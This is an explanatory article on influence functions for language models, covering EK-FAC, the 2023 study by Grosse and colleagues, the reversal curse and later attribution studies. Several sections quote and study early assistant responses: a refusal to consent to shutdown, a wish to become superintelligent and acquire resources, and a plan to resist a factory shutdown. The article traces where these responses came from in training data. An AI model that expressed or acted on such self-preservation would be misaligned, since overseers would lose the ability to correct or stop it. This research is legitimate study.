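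Dai argues that an item did not affect the output if removing it leaves the output unchanged, and that if this holds for every item, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. This conclusion is too strong where training data overlap. If either of two images is enough to teach a model some feature, removing one changes nothing, but removing both may mean the model never learns it. Leaving out a whole artist partly meets this objection, but other artists may have worked in the same style. The experiments are good evidence that no single image or artist was necessary for many of the outputs, but much weaker evidence that no larger group was. It is not yet known whether the same decline occurs in large language models.

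## How the 2023 computation for large language models works

The PBRF requires the inverse of G + λI, and EK-FAC approximates G in a form that is easy to invert. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues combined them to trace the outputs of four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Roger Grosse was then a visiting researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and worked there with two students, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil.

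Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) attributes the earlier limit of a few hundred million parameters to two computationally intensive operations: calculating the inverse-Hessian-vector product and computing a gradient for every candidate training example. EK-FAC removes most of the computation from the first, but the second needed a different solution.

### From a query to a ranked list

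A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. A query consists of a prompt and a completion. In one of the queries, the prompt tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down, and in the completion the assistant refuses. The quantity to explain is

f(θ) = log p(completion | prompt),

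so the model's predictions of the prompt's own tokens don't count. The influence of a training sequence z on this quantity is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

This is Koh and Liang's formula with f in place of the test loss and the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian in place of the Hessian. A positive score means adding another copy of z to the training data would make the completion more likely. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means the completion's probability would be multiplied by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 means it would rise by about 10%. They looked only for sequences with positive scores.

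The computation has four steps:

| Step | How often | What is stored | What reuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit EK-FAC | Once per model | Eigenvectors and eigenvalues for each layer | Every query |
| Take the gradient of f | Once per query | The gradient, until the next step | The next step only |
| Multiply it by the damped inverse | Once per query | A compressed version of the result | Every training sequence |
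| Take each training sequence's gradient and its dot product with the stored results | Once per sequence for each batch of queries | The scores only | All queries in the batch share each gradient |

Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation, because it requires running a large sample of text through the model and finding the eigenvectors of two matrices per layer. After that, the third step takes only a few matrix multiplications per query, whereas LiSSA would have to run again for each query.

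*Kronfluence*, an open-source Python library, divides the work in the same way. One command fits the factors for a trained model, and a second uses them to score every pair of query and training example.

Many of the completions came from a conversational assistant that was larger than any of the four models and had been fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular use. The four models had only gone through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses a large body of general text. The scores therefore help explain how a response became available to a model before fine-tuning, but they can't explain why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another.

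### Fitting EK-FAC to a transformer

Martens and Grosse designed K-FAC for networks that process one input vector per example. A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, one per token. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each vector separately, using two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them.

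Grosse and colleagues computed influence for the MLP weights only and treated all other parameters as fixed. Most of a transformer's parameters are in its MLPs, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. They expected to miss some influence that passes through the other parameters. They were in effect estimating a PBRF in which only the MLP weights can change.

The curvature estimate uses labels sampled from the model. At each position, the model predicts a distribution for the next token from the real preceding tokens, and the label is drawn at random from that distribution. The sampled label is not added to the input, so later predictions are also based on the real text. Pairing real inputs with sampled labels is correct for the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which averages over the inputs in the data. The loss also has to be summed over tokens, because the Fisher matrix would not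 equal the Gauss-Newton Hessian if the loss were averaged.

Sharing weights between tokens causes a harder problem. If aₜ is the layer's input at token t and gₜ is the gradient with respect to its output there, the gradient for the whole sequence is

g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + … + g_T a_Tᵀ.

K-FAC assumes that a layer's gradient for each example is a single outer product. When the gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token, the curvature also depends on how the gradients at different tokens correlate. Suppose a layer has one weight, and the gradient at each of 512 tokens is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the gradients are independent, the average square of their sum is 512. If they always have the same sign, it is 512², or 262,144.

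Either case alone would need only a rescaling of the ordinary K-FAC estimate, but a real layer probably has directions of both kinds. Grosse and colleagues suggested that gradients along grammar-related directions might be largely independent from token to token, while those along directions related to a passage's topic would correlate over long distances. Earlier extensions of K-FAC to image and recurrent networks had handled shared weights by making extra probabilistic assumptions, but it was unclear whether these would hold for transformers.

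Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to avoid this problem. They fitted A and S as if all tokens were independent, and took the eigenvectors from these matrices. For the eigenvalues, they summed each sequence's gradient over its tokens, rotated the sum into the eigenvector basis, squared the entries and averaged them across sequences. In the one-weight example, this gives the right curvature in both cases. Assuming independence for the eigenvalues too would make the curvature 512 times too small when the signs always agree, and the undamped inverse 512 times too large.

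The eigenvalue correction brought only modest gains when George and colleagues used it to speed up training, but here it corrects errors that could badly distort a ranking. It doesn't correct the eigenvectors, so EK-FAC still misses part of the curvature if correlations between tokens create directions that A and S don't contain.

The computation sets the damping term λ separately for each layer, at 0.1 times the mean of that layer's eigenvalues. Damping multiplies the response in a direction of curvature h by h/(h + λ), so a direction of average curvature keeps 91% of its undamped response, one with a tenth of the average keeps half, and one with a hundredth keeps 9%. The flattest directions therefore contribute much less than they would in the classical formula. Scaling λ with the mean eigenvalue makes damping comparable across layers whose gradients differ in size. The factor of 0.1 is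 a choice, and a different factor would define a somewhat different PBRF.

### The memory for the curvature

For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores M² numbers for the eigenvectors of A, P² for the eigenvectors of S and MP eigenvalues. Dividing by the layer's MP weights gives the overhead:

M/P + P/M + 1.

For a square layer, the overhead is 3 times the weights. The first matrix in an MLP commonly makes the vector four times wider, so P = 4M and the overhead is 0.25 + 4 + 1 = 5.25 times the weights. The second matrix narrows the vector again and has the same overhead. In both matrices, most of the overhead comes from the eigenvectors on the wide side.

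That was too much for the 52-billion-parameter model. Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two blocks each, which ignores correlations between the two halves of a layer's inputs and between the two halves of its outputs. The split halves the storage for eigenvectors and lowers the overhead from 5.25 to 3.125. It also cuts the work of finding them to about a quarter, because that work grows with the cube of a matrix's size.

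The researchers tested the shortcut on the 810-million-parameter model with five queries. The scores correlated well with those from the full EK-FAC, with only a slight loss. This is reassuring but indirect evidence that the shortcut works on the 52-billion-parameter model, where they needed it.

### Gradients for ten million sequences

Once the curvature has been computed, the main expense is computing the training gradients. Computing one for every sequence in the pretraining data would cost about as much as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars in 2023. Each new query would cost that much again unless queries could share the gradient computation.

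Grosse and colleagues first tried to narrow the search with a text-search score, a slightly modified version of BM25. It gives each token a weight that depends on how rare the token is. If n of the C documents in the corpus contain it, the weight is

log( (C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1 ).

In a corpus of a million documents, a token found in half of them has a weight of 0.7, and one found in only 100 has a weight of 9.2. A document's score is the sum of the weights of the tokens it shares with the query. The 2023 computation covered only the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query.

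The filter made the search feasible but biased the results. A passage with the same theme as the query but different wording would rarely reach the top 10,000, so the filter would hide cases in which a model had learned something more abstract than wording. It also made queries hard to compare, because a difference in their influential sequences could come from the model or just from the text search. Grosse (2023) described the filter as unworkable for this reason in a talk that December, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*.

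The filter was still useful for deciding how much unfiltered data to search. Grosse and colleagues fitted a curve to the highest scores in a sample of unfiltered sequences and used it to estimate how many sequences they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million, and they scanned at least 10 million to be safe. Ten million sequences of 512 tokens contain about 5 billion tokens, only a fraction of the pretraining data, so the scans probably missed some sequences with higher scores than any they found.

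Ten million gradients per query is still a lot, but a training sequence's gradient is the same for every query. If the results of the third step for many queries fit in memory together, each training gradient has to be computed only once for all of them. However, each result is as large as the MLP weights, so only a handful fit. Saving the training gradients to disk doesn't help, because loading them takes longer than computing them again.

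Grosse and colleagues solved this by compressing the query gradients. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r outer products, so storing it takes r(M + P) numbers instead of MP. Before multiplication by the inverse, a query's gradient is a sum of at most one outer product per token, so its rank is small. K-FAC's formula S⁻¹VA⁻¹ would keep the rank small, since multiplying a matrix from either side can't raise its rank. EK-FAC can raise the rank because it divides each rotated entry by a separate number.

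Compressing the matrices to rank 32 barely changed the scores on the 52-billion-parameter model. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, a rank-32 matrix can be stored as 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million, which is 25 times fewer. For a layer with ten times as many inputs and outputs, it takes 250 times fewer.

Hundreds of compressed queries could fit in memory, according to the paper. Grosse mentioned batches of about 50, which would need 10 million training gradients instead of the 500 million needed to process the queries separately. Computing these gradients still took far more computation than any other step in most of the experiments, and a query that arrives after the scan requires another scan. *LoRIF* (2026) compresses the training gradients instead, storing them as low-rank factors that later queries can reuse.

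### Splitting a score by layer and token

EK-FAC has a separate block of curvature for each layer, so a score is a sum of one term per layer:

Σ_ℓ −∇f_ℓᵀ (G_ℓ + λ_ℓI)⁻¹ ∇L_ℓ(z).

Here ℓ numbers the layers, and each gradient includes only that layer's weights. The full Gauss-Newton Hessian also has entries that link different layers, so with it the influence would not divide cleanly by layer. Ignoring those entries introduces error, but it allows us to examine where in the network a training sequence has its effect. Several earlier studies had computed influence for only the last layer to save time, and the layer scores show what this leaves out.

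The training gradient is also a sum over tokens, so each layer's term divides into one score per token. A sequence of 512 tokens gives a grid of scores with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Grosse and colleagues used these scores to colour the text of influential sequences, which helps readers find the influential sentence or phrase in a long passage.

The colours can be misleading for single tokens. The model's prediction at each position is for the following token, so if "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the colour falls on "President". A more serious problem is that the gradient at one position contains information from the whole sequence. The layer's input aₜ at that position depends on earlier tokens through attention, and the output gradient gₜ depends on the losses at later ones. If a model gathers information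 about a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may get a high score even though the information came from the words before it. Grosse and colleagues also learned little from whether a token's score was positive or negative.

They therefore derived a second kind of token score, which estimates what would happen if a single token were erased. For a token as something to predict, erasing it means dropping its term from the loss. Computing this separately for 512 tokens would be slow, but two runs of the model are enough. Let θ′ be the parameters after a small step α in the direction G⁻¹∇f, which makes the query's completion more likely. The score of token t is then approximately

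[ log p(token t; θ′) − log p(token t; θ) ] / α.

If a token becomes more likely along with the completion, predicting that token supports the completion. A similar calculation with two backward passes estimates each token's effect as an input by scaling the vector that represents it.

One query has the prompt "Water is composed of" and the completion "hydrogen and oxygen". The most influential sequence the scan found is a passage about hydrogen cars that contains the same statement. The simple scores give high influence to the word "of". The erasure scores give the most influence to "water" as an input and "hydrogen" as a prediction, which is much easier to understand. Even so, most of the published illustrations use the simple scores.

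Grosse and colleagues also used token scores to filter the results, because sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often seemed unrelated to the query. For each sequence, they divided the square root of the sum of squared token scores by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if one token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally, 0.58 if three do and 0.04 if all 512 do. They marked a sequence as spurious if the ratio was above 2/3, which catches sequences where one or two tokens dominate.

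Unless they noted otherwise, the top sequence they displayed for a query is the highest-ranked one that passed this filter. They did not know whether the excluded sequences were errors in the algorithm or real influences. The filter makes the examples easier to interpret, but it also removes some of the cases most likely to reveal a fault in the method.

### Checks against the PBRF

The team did not expect EK-FAC to be accurate. Grosse said in the talk that they "originally thought of this as a kind of naive baseline" because such a fast computation seemed unlikely to give good results. An influence score also has no later updates to correct errors in the inverse, whereas training does.

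Grosse and colleagues compared three methods with the PBRF: EK-FAC, LiSSA and a plain dot product between the two gradients, which ignores curvature. The small-scale tests used two regression data sets (concrete strength and building energy efficiency) and three image data sets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10). The networks were fully connected with two hidden layers, except for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each task, they picked ten test examples at random and estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on the loss for each test example. To find the true PBRF, they minimized its objective directly until the optimizer converged.

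On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA scores had a higher Pearson correlation with the PBRF than dot products did, and EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster over the ten test examples, even counting the time to fit its factors. LiSSA ran a separate solve for each test example, with as many steps as there were training examples, so EK-FAC's speed advantage grows with the number of queries.

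The same order held for the 810-million-parameter language model, where they averaged the correlations over five queries. This test is less certain, because they could only approximate the PBRF by running the optimizer for many steps. For a model of that size, they could not be confident that the result was close to the true minimum.

The value of matching LiSSA depends on how well LiSSA itself works. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) derives rules for choosing LiSSA's settings and tests them on ImageNet classifiers. For a ResNet-18, LiSSA converged faster with batches of at least the recommended 100 examples than with smaller ones, even when ten small-batch runs were averaged. For some pairs of training and test images, LiSSA and the PBRF both gave large influence values, but the values disagreed. A good solver therefore does not guarantee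 a close match with the PBRF, so direct comparisons with the PBRF are more important evidence for EK-FAC than comparisons with LiSSA.

Grosse and colleagues also tested what the curvature adds to an actual search. Using the 810-million-parameter model, they ranked 100,000 training sequences by EK-FAC and by the plain dot product, which leaves out the curvature. One query was "Inflation is often measured using", with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". Of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences, 36 contained "inflation", "measure" or "consumer price index", compared with 10 of the dot product's top 50. EK-FAC's first result was an article on pensions that explains how the index measures inflation, while the dot product's was a glossary of terms for damaged cars.

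For the shutdown query, the dot product ranked a craft tutorial first. EK-FAC's top result was a talk about Spartan warriors, which shares little with the completion except the phrase "as long as possible". Shared wording is a weak standard for judging the methods, since a text search would find it better than either. But both methods used the same gradients, so the difference between their rankings comes from the curvature.

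Grosse and colleagues had no PBRF to check their estimates against for the models that mattered most, those with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. For the largest, they also used the two-block shortcut. They measured the correlations on 500 training sequences per query, whereas the searches selected a few dozen sequences from more than 10 million. Estimates can correlate well with the PBRF over an ordinary sample and still be wrong among the most extreme scores, where unusual sequences and errors in the flat directions have the greatest effect.

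EK-FAC can also provide a first approximation that a slower solver then improves. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), which Grosse co-authored, uses EK-FAC to guide a LiSSA-like iteration. The first step gives the same answer as EK-FAC, and later steps reduce the error caused by EK-FAC's factored curvature.

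## What influence studies found in pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues ran their searches to find out whether a language model copies its responses from training passages or learns something more abstract from them. If it copies, the most influential sequences should contain nearly the same sentences as the response. If it has learned a general idea, the most influential sequences should share that idea, whatever their wording.

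### From shared words to shared themes

In the shutdown query, the assistant refuses to consent and says that it enjoys living and learning and "would prefer to continue existing". For the model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences all share short strings of words with this query but have little or nothing to do with its meaning. One is a news report on Israeli politics that says a government without a majority "has no right to continue existing". Another describes Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority".

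For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence is a science-fiction scene in which a crew is about to leave a spaceship and its computer, Hal. One of them suspects that Hal is lonely, and Hal asks why they can't stay. In the next sequence, a man close to dying of thirst in a desert faces a snake. Both passages are about staying alive or being left behind, though neither shares much wording with the query and the desert story has no AI in it.

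Grosse and colleagues found the same contrast for most of their other queries:

| Query | Influential sequence, 810 million parameters | Score | Influential sequence, 52 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI should trade some harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody that contains "a race to the bottom", as the response does | 0.681 | An article on designing safe objectives for a cleaning robot | 0.126 |
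| A joke account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the response mentions | 2.570 | A satire about Scottish villages after Brexit | 0.096 |
| A word problem about selling clips | A legal text about the clips on an elevator hoist | 0.411 | A worked example that adds up and averages numbers of friends | 0.081 |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | A binary search written in Java | 0.015 |
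| How economists measure inflation | A textbook passage that names the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | Study notes that name the Consumer Price Index | 0.055 |

The inflation query is the exception. For simple facts, even the smallest model's influential sequences often contain the answer. The larger model has the lower score in every row, so a single displayed sequence has less influence on it.

These examples depend on human selection and judgement. The sequences in the table are not always the highest-ranked. For the large model, the friends passage ranked second and the Java code third. To get a broader view, Grosse and colleagues asked crowdworkers to summarize the top sequences for seven queries and explain how each related to its query. The workers found most of the sequences relevant, but asking people to explain a connection also encourages them to find one.

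A test with translated queries doesn't have this weakness. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and for "Water is composed of", translated both queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same English sequences against the translations. In the 810-million-parameter model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size. Shared wording can't explain this, and nobody had to judge whether a passage was relevant. The test covered only two queries, but it is the best evidence in the study that larger models learn more from meaning and less from wording.

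### Where in the network the influence lies

Because EK-FAC gives each layer its own influence score, Grosse and colleagues could also examine which layers a training sequence affects. They averaged the layer scores of the top 500 sequences for each of 50 queries on the 52-billion-parameter model. Overall, the lower, middle and upper layers had nearly equal shares of the influence.

Individual queries differed much more. For famous quotations and simple facts, the influence was mostly in the upper layers, which are closest to the choice of the next word. For mathematics, code and translation, it was mostly in the middle layers. For queries in which the assistant played a character, it was also mostly in the middle layers, with some at both ends.

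The researchers then ranked sequences using only a third of the layers at a time. In one query, the assistant says its goal is to become superintelligent and acquire resources "in order to survive and thrive". With only the upper layers, the top sequence was a management text about companies that innovate fast enough to "survive and thrive". With only the lower layers, it was a passage about fake "superintelligent video". With only the middle layers, it was an article arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its own off switch.

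The researchers chose these sequences from the 10,000 with the highest scores over all layers, so they may have missed others that matter to only one part of the network. The result is still a reason to distrust earlier studies that scored only the last layer to save time. In a language model, doing so would favour matches in wording and miss many of the more abstract ones.

### How concentrated the influence is

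Influence is very unevenly spread over the training data. Grosse and colleagues examined the 500 highest scores among 5 million sequences and found that, for most queries, they followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For the shutdown query, the fitted distribution has no finite standard deviation. A longer search can therefore always turn up a sequence with a much higher score than any found so far, and the researchers searched only part of the pretraining data.

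In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. These figures leave out negative scores, so they may understate the concentration. If millions of sequences slightly raise or lower a response's probability at random, their effects mostly cancel, but counting only the increases makes their total look large.

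Despite this concentration, no single sequence had much effect. Grosse and colleagues plotted the scores for eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1. The scores are in nats, units of information in which an outcome with probability p carries −log p, using the natural logarithm. A 20-token sentence carries about 14 nats if the model gives each token a probability of one half. If the model had learned the sentence from one document, another copy of that document should raise the sentence's log-probability by a good part of those 14 nats. An effect of 0.1 suggests that the model learned the response from a great many sequences, each contributing a little.

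Low scores alone don't rule out recitation, however. For a prompt containing the start of the opening line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, the 52-billion-parameter model's highest-scoring training sequence is a book review that quotes the whole line, with a score of only 0.009. The model has surely memorized this sentence. But the line appears in many documents, and another copy changes a model little if it already assigns the line high probability.

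The content of the top sequences is therefore better evidence than the size of their scores. For six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, the most influential sequences contained the passage itself. For the assistant's ordinary responses, Grosse and colleagues found no copied sentences and no paragraph whose flow of ideas the assistant had followed. Because they checked the sequences that the text search had selected, where shared wording is most likely, this is strong evidence against word-for-word recitation in the responses they examined. A model could still have memorized a passage in a form that shares few words with it.

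### Playing a misaligned AI

Three of the queries come from an early version of Anthropic's assistant that sometimes spoke like an AI hostile to human control. Two are the shutdown refusal and the stated wish for superintelligence, and the third is a plan for making paperclips. Asked to think like a "superintelligent goal-directed agent", the assistant proposed to defend its factory against attempts to shut down production and to keep going until resources ran out.

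The smallest model's most influential sequence for the paperclip query was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. The largest model's most influential sequences for the paperclip and superintelligence queries were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. Many of those for the paperclip query discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal at humanity's expense. For the shutdown query, the largest model's most influential sequences were mostly science fiction about humanlike machines, many of which want to preserve themselves.

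Grosse and colleagues considered two explanations for this behaviour: the model may imitate characters and arguments from its training data, or it may represent an agent with goals and work out what that agent should do. They favoured imitation, because the top sequences describe AIs that behave this way, and none that they saw involved complex planning. They called this only weak evidence against planning, since a general ability to plan could come from so many examples that none of them would rank highly. The scores also come from pretrained models, so they don't measure what fine-tuning added to the assistant's behaviour.

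### Word order and the reversal curse

For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the influential sequences consistently mentioned the first president before naming George Washington. In the larger models, this held even when the phrasing varied considerably. Grosse and colleagues tested the pattern with sequences they wrote themselves, since the formula can also score text that was not in the training data.

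One test used an invented fact, which the model could not have learned already: "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." In the query, the name was the completion and the rest of the sentence was the prompt. Rewordings of the fact had high influence as long as the name came last. Changes to the meaning lowered the influence, and removing the name brought it close to zero.

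Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", also sharply lowered the influence. The remaining influence stayed the same when the researchers deleted everything about the presidency. The model had apparently become more likely to produce the name in general, without learning to connect it to the presidency. Tests with an invented substance, "gleem", composed of "hydrogenium and oxium", gave the same results.

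The effect also appears in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 sequences had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Swapping the two languages usually cut a sequence's influence by at least a factor of ten. In one published example the drop was smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030, which is not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggested that word order matters because a transformer's lower layers begin to process the words it has read, while its upper layers settle on the next word. Training on "George Washington was the first President" changes how the lower layers represent Washington and how the upper layers predict "President". A query with the order reversed needs the lower layers to represent "President" and the upper layers to predict "Washington". Because layers don't share weights, a change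 to one doesn't carry over to the other.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same failure by training models. They made up facts about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and wrote 30 versions of each. Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, on these sentences, and then asked about the facts in both orders:

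| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The model had not even partly learned the reversed facts. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same training set. This fits the Astrobia result closely. If training on a name only makes that name more likely in general, training should raise the probability of every name in the set equally, giving the correct one no advantage.

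Larger models, more data and extra facts in both orders did not help models reverse a fact. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so the failure lies in what they learn from training text, not in their ability to reason about it.

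This is the clearest case of an influence result that anticipated a training result. Grosse and colleagues published in August 2023, a month before Berglund and colleagues, who discovered the effect independently. The two studies also make up for each other's weaknesses. The influence scores concern pretraining but rest on a series of approximations. Berglund and colleagues measured the results of real training, but they used fine-tuning on artificial facts. They also cite Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic data and likewise found no reversal at all.

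Grosse and colleagues had warned that full training might overcome the effect in ways their method can't capture. Ordinary left-to-right training evidently doesn't overcome it, but other kinds of training can. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which predicts only the next word. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed facts.

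### Facts and procedures

Grosse and colleagues had seen their largest model draw on worked solutions when it solved a word problem, but they studied only a few mathematical queries. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) systematically compared reasoning with recalling facts. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points and linear equations.

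If a model answers a question by retrieving the answer from its training data, the document containing that answer should be influential. Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, though the larger model's questions were more obscure. For mathematical questions, they found the answer for 7.4% of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's.

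The documents that ranked highly for mathematics questions often demonstrated a method. The top 100 documents included a formula or program for calculating slopes for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. Documents also tended to have similar scores for different questions of the same type, as one would expect if the model applies the same procedure to different numbers. This held for three of the four combinations of model and task. Scores were mostly uncorrelated for questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, although some of the correlation among the reasoning questions seemed to come from the way the steps were laid out.

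The models might depend on rare documents with the exact calculations, which the random sample could have missed because it was a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues replied that the sample did contain such calculations and that these had little influence. This is convincing for arithmetic, where they found steps of the answer outside the top 500 documents for 13 of 20 questions. They found only three such steps for slopes and equations, so the objection is stronger there.

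They also used fine-tuned models, which follow instructions better, to write the answers and compute the query gradients, but took the curvature and the document gradients from the pretrained versions. This assumes that fine-tuning changed little that matters to the scores.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that many of the examples that influenced a model's answer to a factual question stated the fact. Others only made the answer more plausible, for instance by raising the probability of a common name. As models grew and trained on more data, the influential examples were more often ones that stated the fact.

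### Social reasoning in an open model

Cohere and Anthropic keep their pretraining data private, so outsiders can't repeat these searches. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo3-7B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed and released along with its training data. The paper examines which kinds of text support social reasoning, such as judging what people feel or intend.

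They scored documents with TrackStar, another gradient-based method, instead of EK-FAC. Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the documents into 576 categories (24 topics by 24 formats) and combined the scores within each one. They sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents, or about 10,000 per category. Averaging over that many documents reduces the noise and the need to interpret hand-picked examples, but it can't show which passages mattered.

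Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) describes a comparison of four benchmarks, which tested reasoning and knowledge in both social subjects and science. SocialIQA, the social reasoning benchmark, depended unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. The benchmark for social science knowledge was much more like the two science benchmarks, which drew on technical and explanatory text. Learning facts about society and learning to interpret people therefore seem to depend on different material.

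To check this, Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain documents. Unlearning the most influential literature lowered the SocialIQA score more than unlearning random literature did. Both groups were literature, so the influence scores must have reflected something more specific than the category. The researchers call this partial causal validation, and unlearning is a weaker test than retraining without the documents. Unlearning also had selective effects in two other open models, but different categories mattered, so the map for OLMo is not a general guide to choosing training data.

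### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence*, did retrain their models, which was feasible because the models had only 67 million parameters. Earlier research had shown that language models can learn a grammatical rule even when every sentence that directly shows it is removed from the training data. Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find out which other sentences teach the rule.

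One of their 15 grammatical phenomena concerns words like "themselves". In "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", the last word has to agree with "adults", although "Victoria" is closer. The researchers filtered out other sentences with this structure, which would be direct evidence, from a Wikipedia corpus. They then ranked the remaining sentences with EK-FAC and took the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus. One of these was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same kind of agreement but no clause in between.

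They removed these sentences, trained again from the same starting parameters, and tested the new model on sentence pairs not used for the ranking. As a control, they removed random sentences of the same length with similarly common words. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five of their models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with only 0.3 when they removed the evidence for another phenomenon.

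Shared vocabulary explains little of this. The influential sentences were only 15% to 33% more similar in wording to the test sentences than random ones were, and removing the sentences with the most similar wording did less harm. Structure mattered more. For the 11 phenomena where a comparison was possible, the influential sentences met parts of the structural definition at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

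Differences in the queries probably explain why this result differs from that of the 2023 study, where shared words dominated the results for a model 12 times as large. Grosse and colleagues traced one response at a time, while each query here combined hundreds of sentence pairs, which would tend to average out the effects of particular words. Dai and colleagues also adjusted the scores to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking.

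The largest losses were mostly in phenomena that the models had barely learned. On one type of question, accuracy was 31% before any removal, worse than guessing. A large drop there may reflect a shift in a weak preference rather than the loss of a rule. The full check required 270 trained models and about 5,700 GPU hours, so repeating it with models of billions of parameters would be extremely expensive.

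## How accurate the estimates are, and whether curvature earns its cost

Dai and colleagues started from the influence scores and retrained without the highest-ranked sentences. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, instead first chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences containing it. They then checked whether influence scores for the model trained on all the data identified the removed sentences. Those sentences served as known correct answers, so nobody had to judge by eye whether a highly ranked passage was relevant.

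### Removing a pattern and searching for it

The models had the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The largest trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and freely licensed text. An automatic parser labelled the grammar of every sentence, which made it possible to filter out four patterns:

- Existential "there": "There are few cars" is grammatical, but "There are all cars" is not.
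- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself".
- Wh-islands: "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"
- Negative polarity items: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".

A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Sindlinger and colleagues traced only pairs that the full model passed and the filtered model failed, because on those pairs the removed sentences apparently made the difference. For each training sentence, they subtracted its influence on the wrong sentence of the pair from its influence on the right one, which cancels much of what the two have in common. They ranked 5 million training sentences by this difference and measured precision at 10, the share of the top ten that contain the pattern. These are the results for the largest models, with the best influence method for each row:

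| Pattern or fact | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Guessing gives 50% on the grammatical pairs, so the filtered model did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on three of the four patterns.

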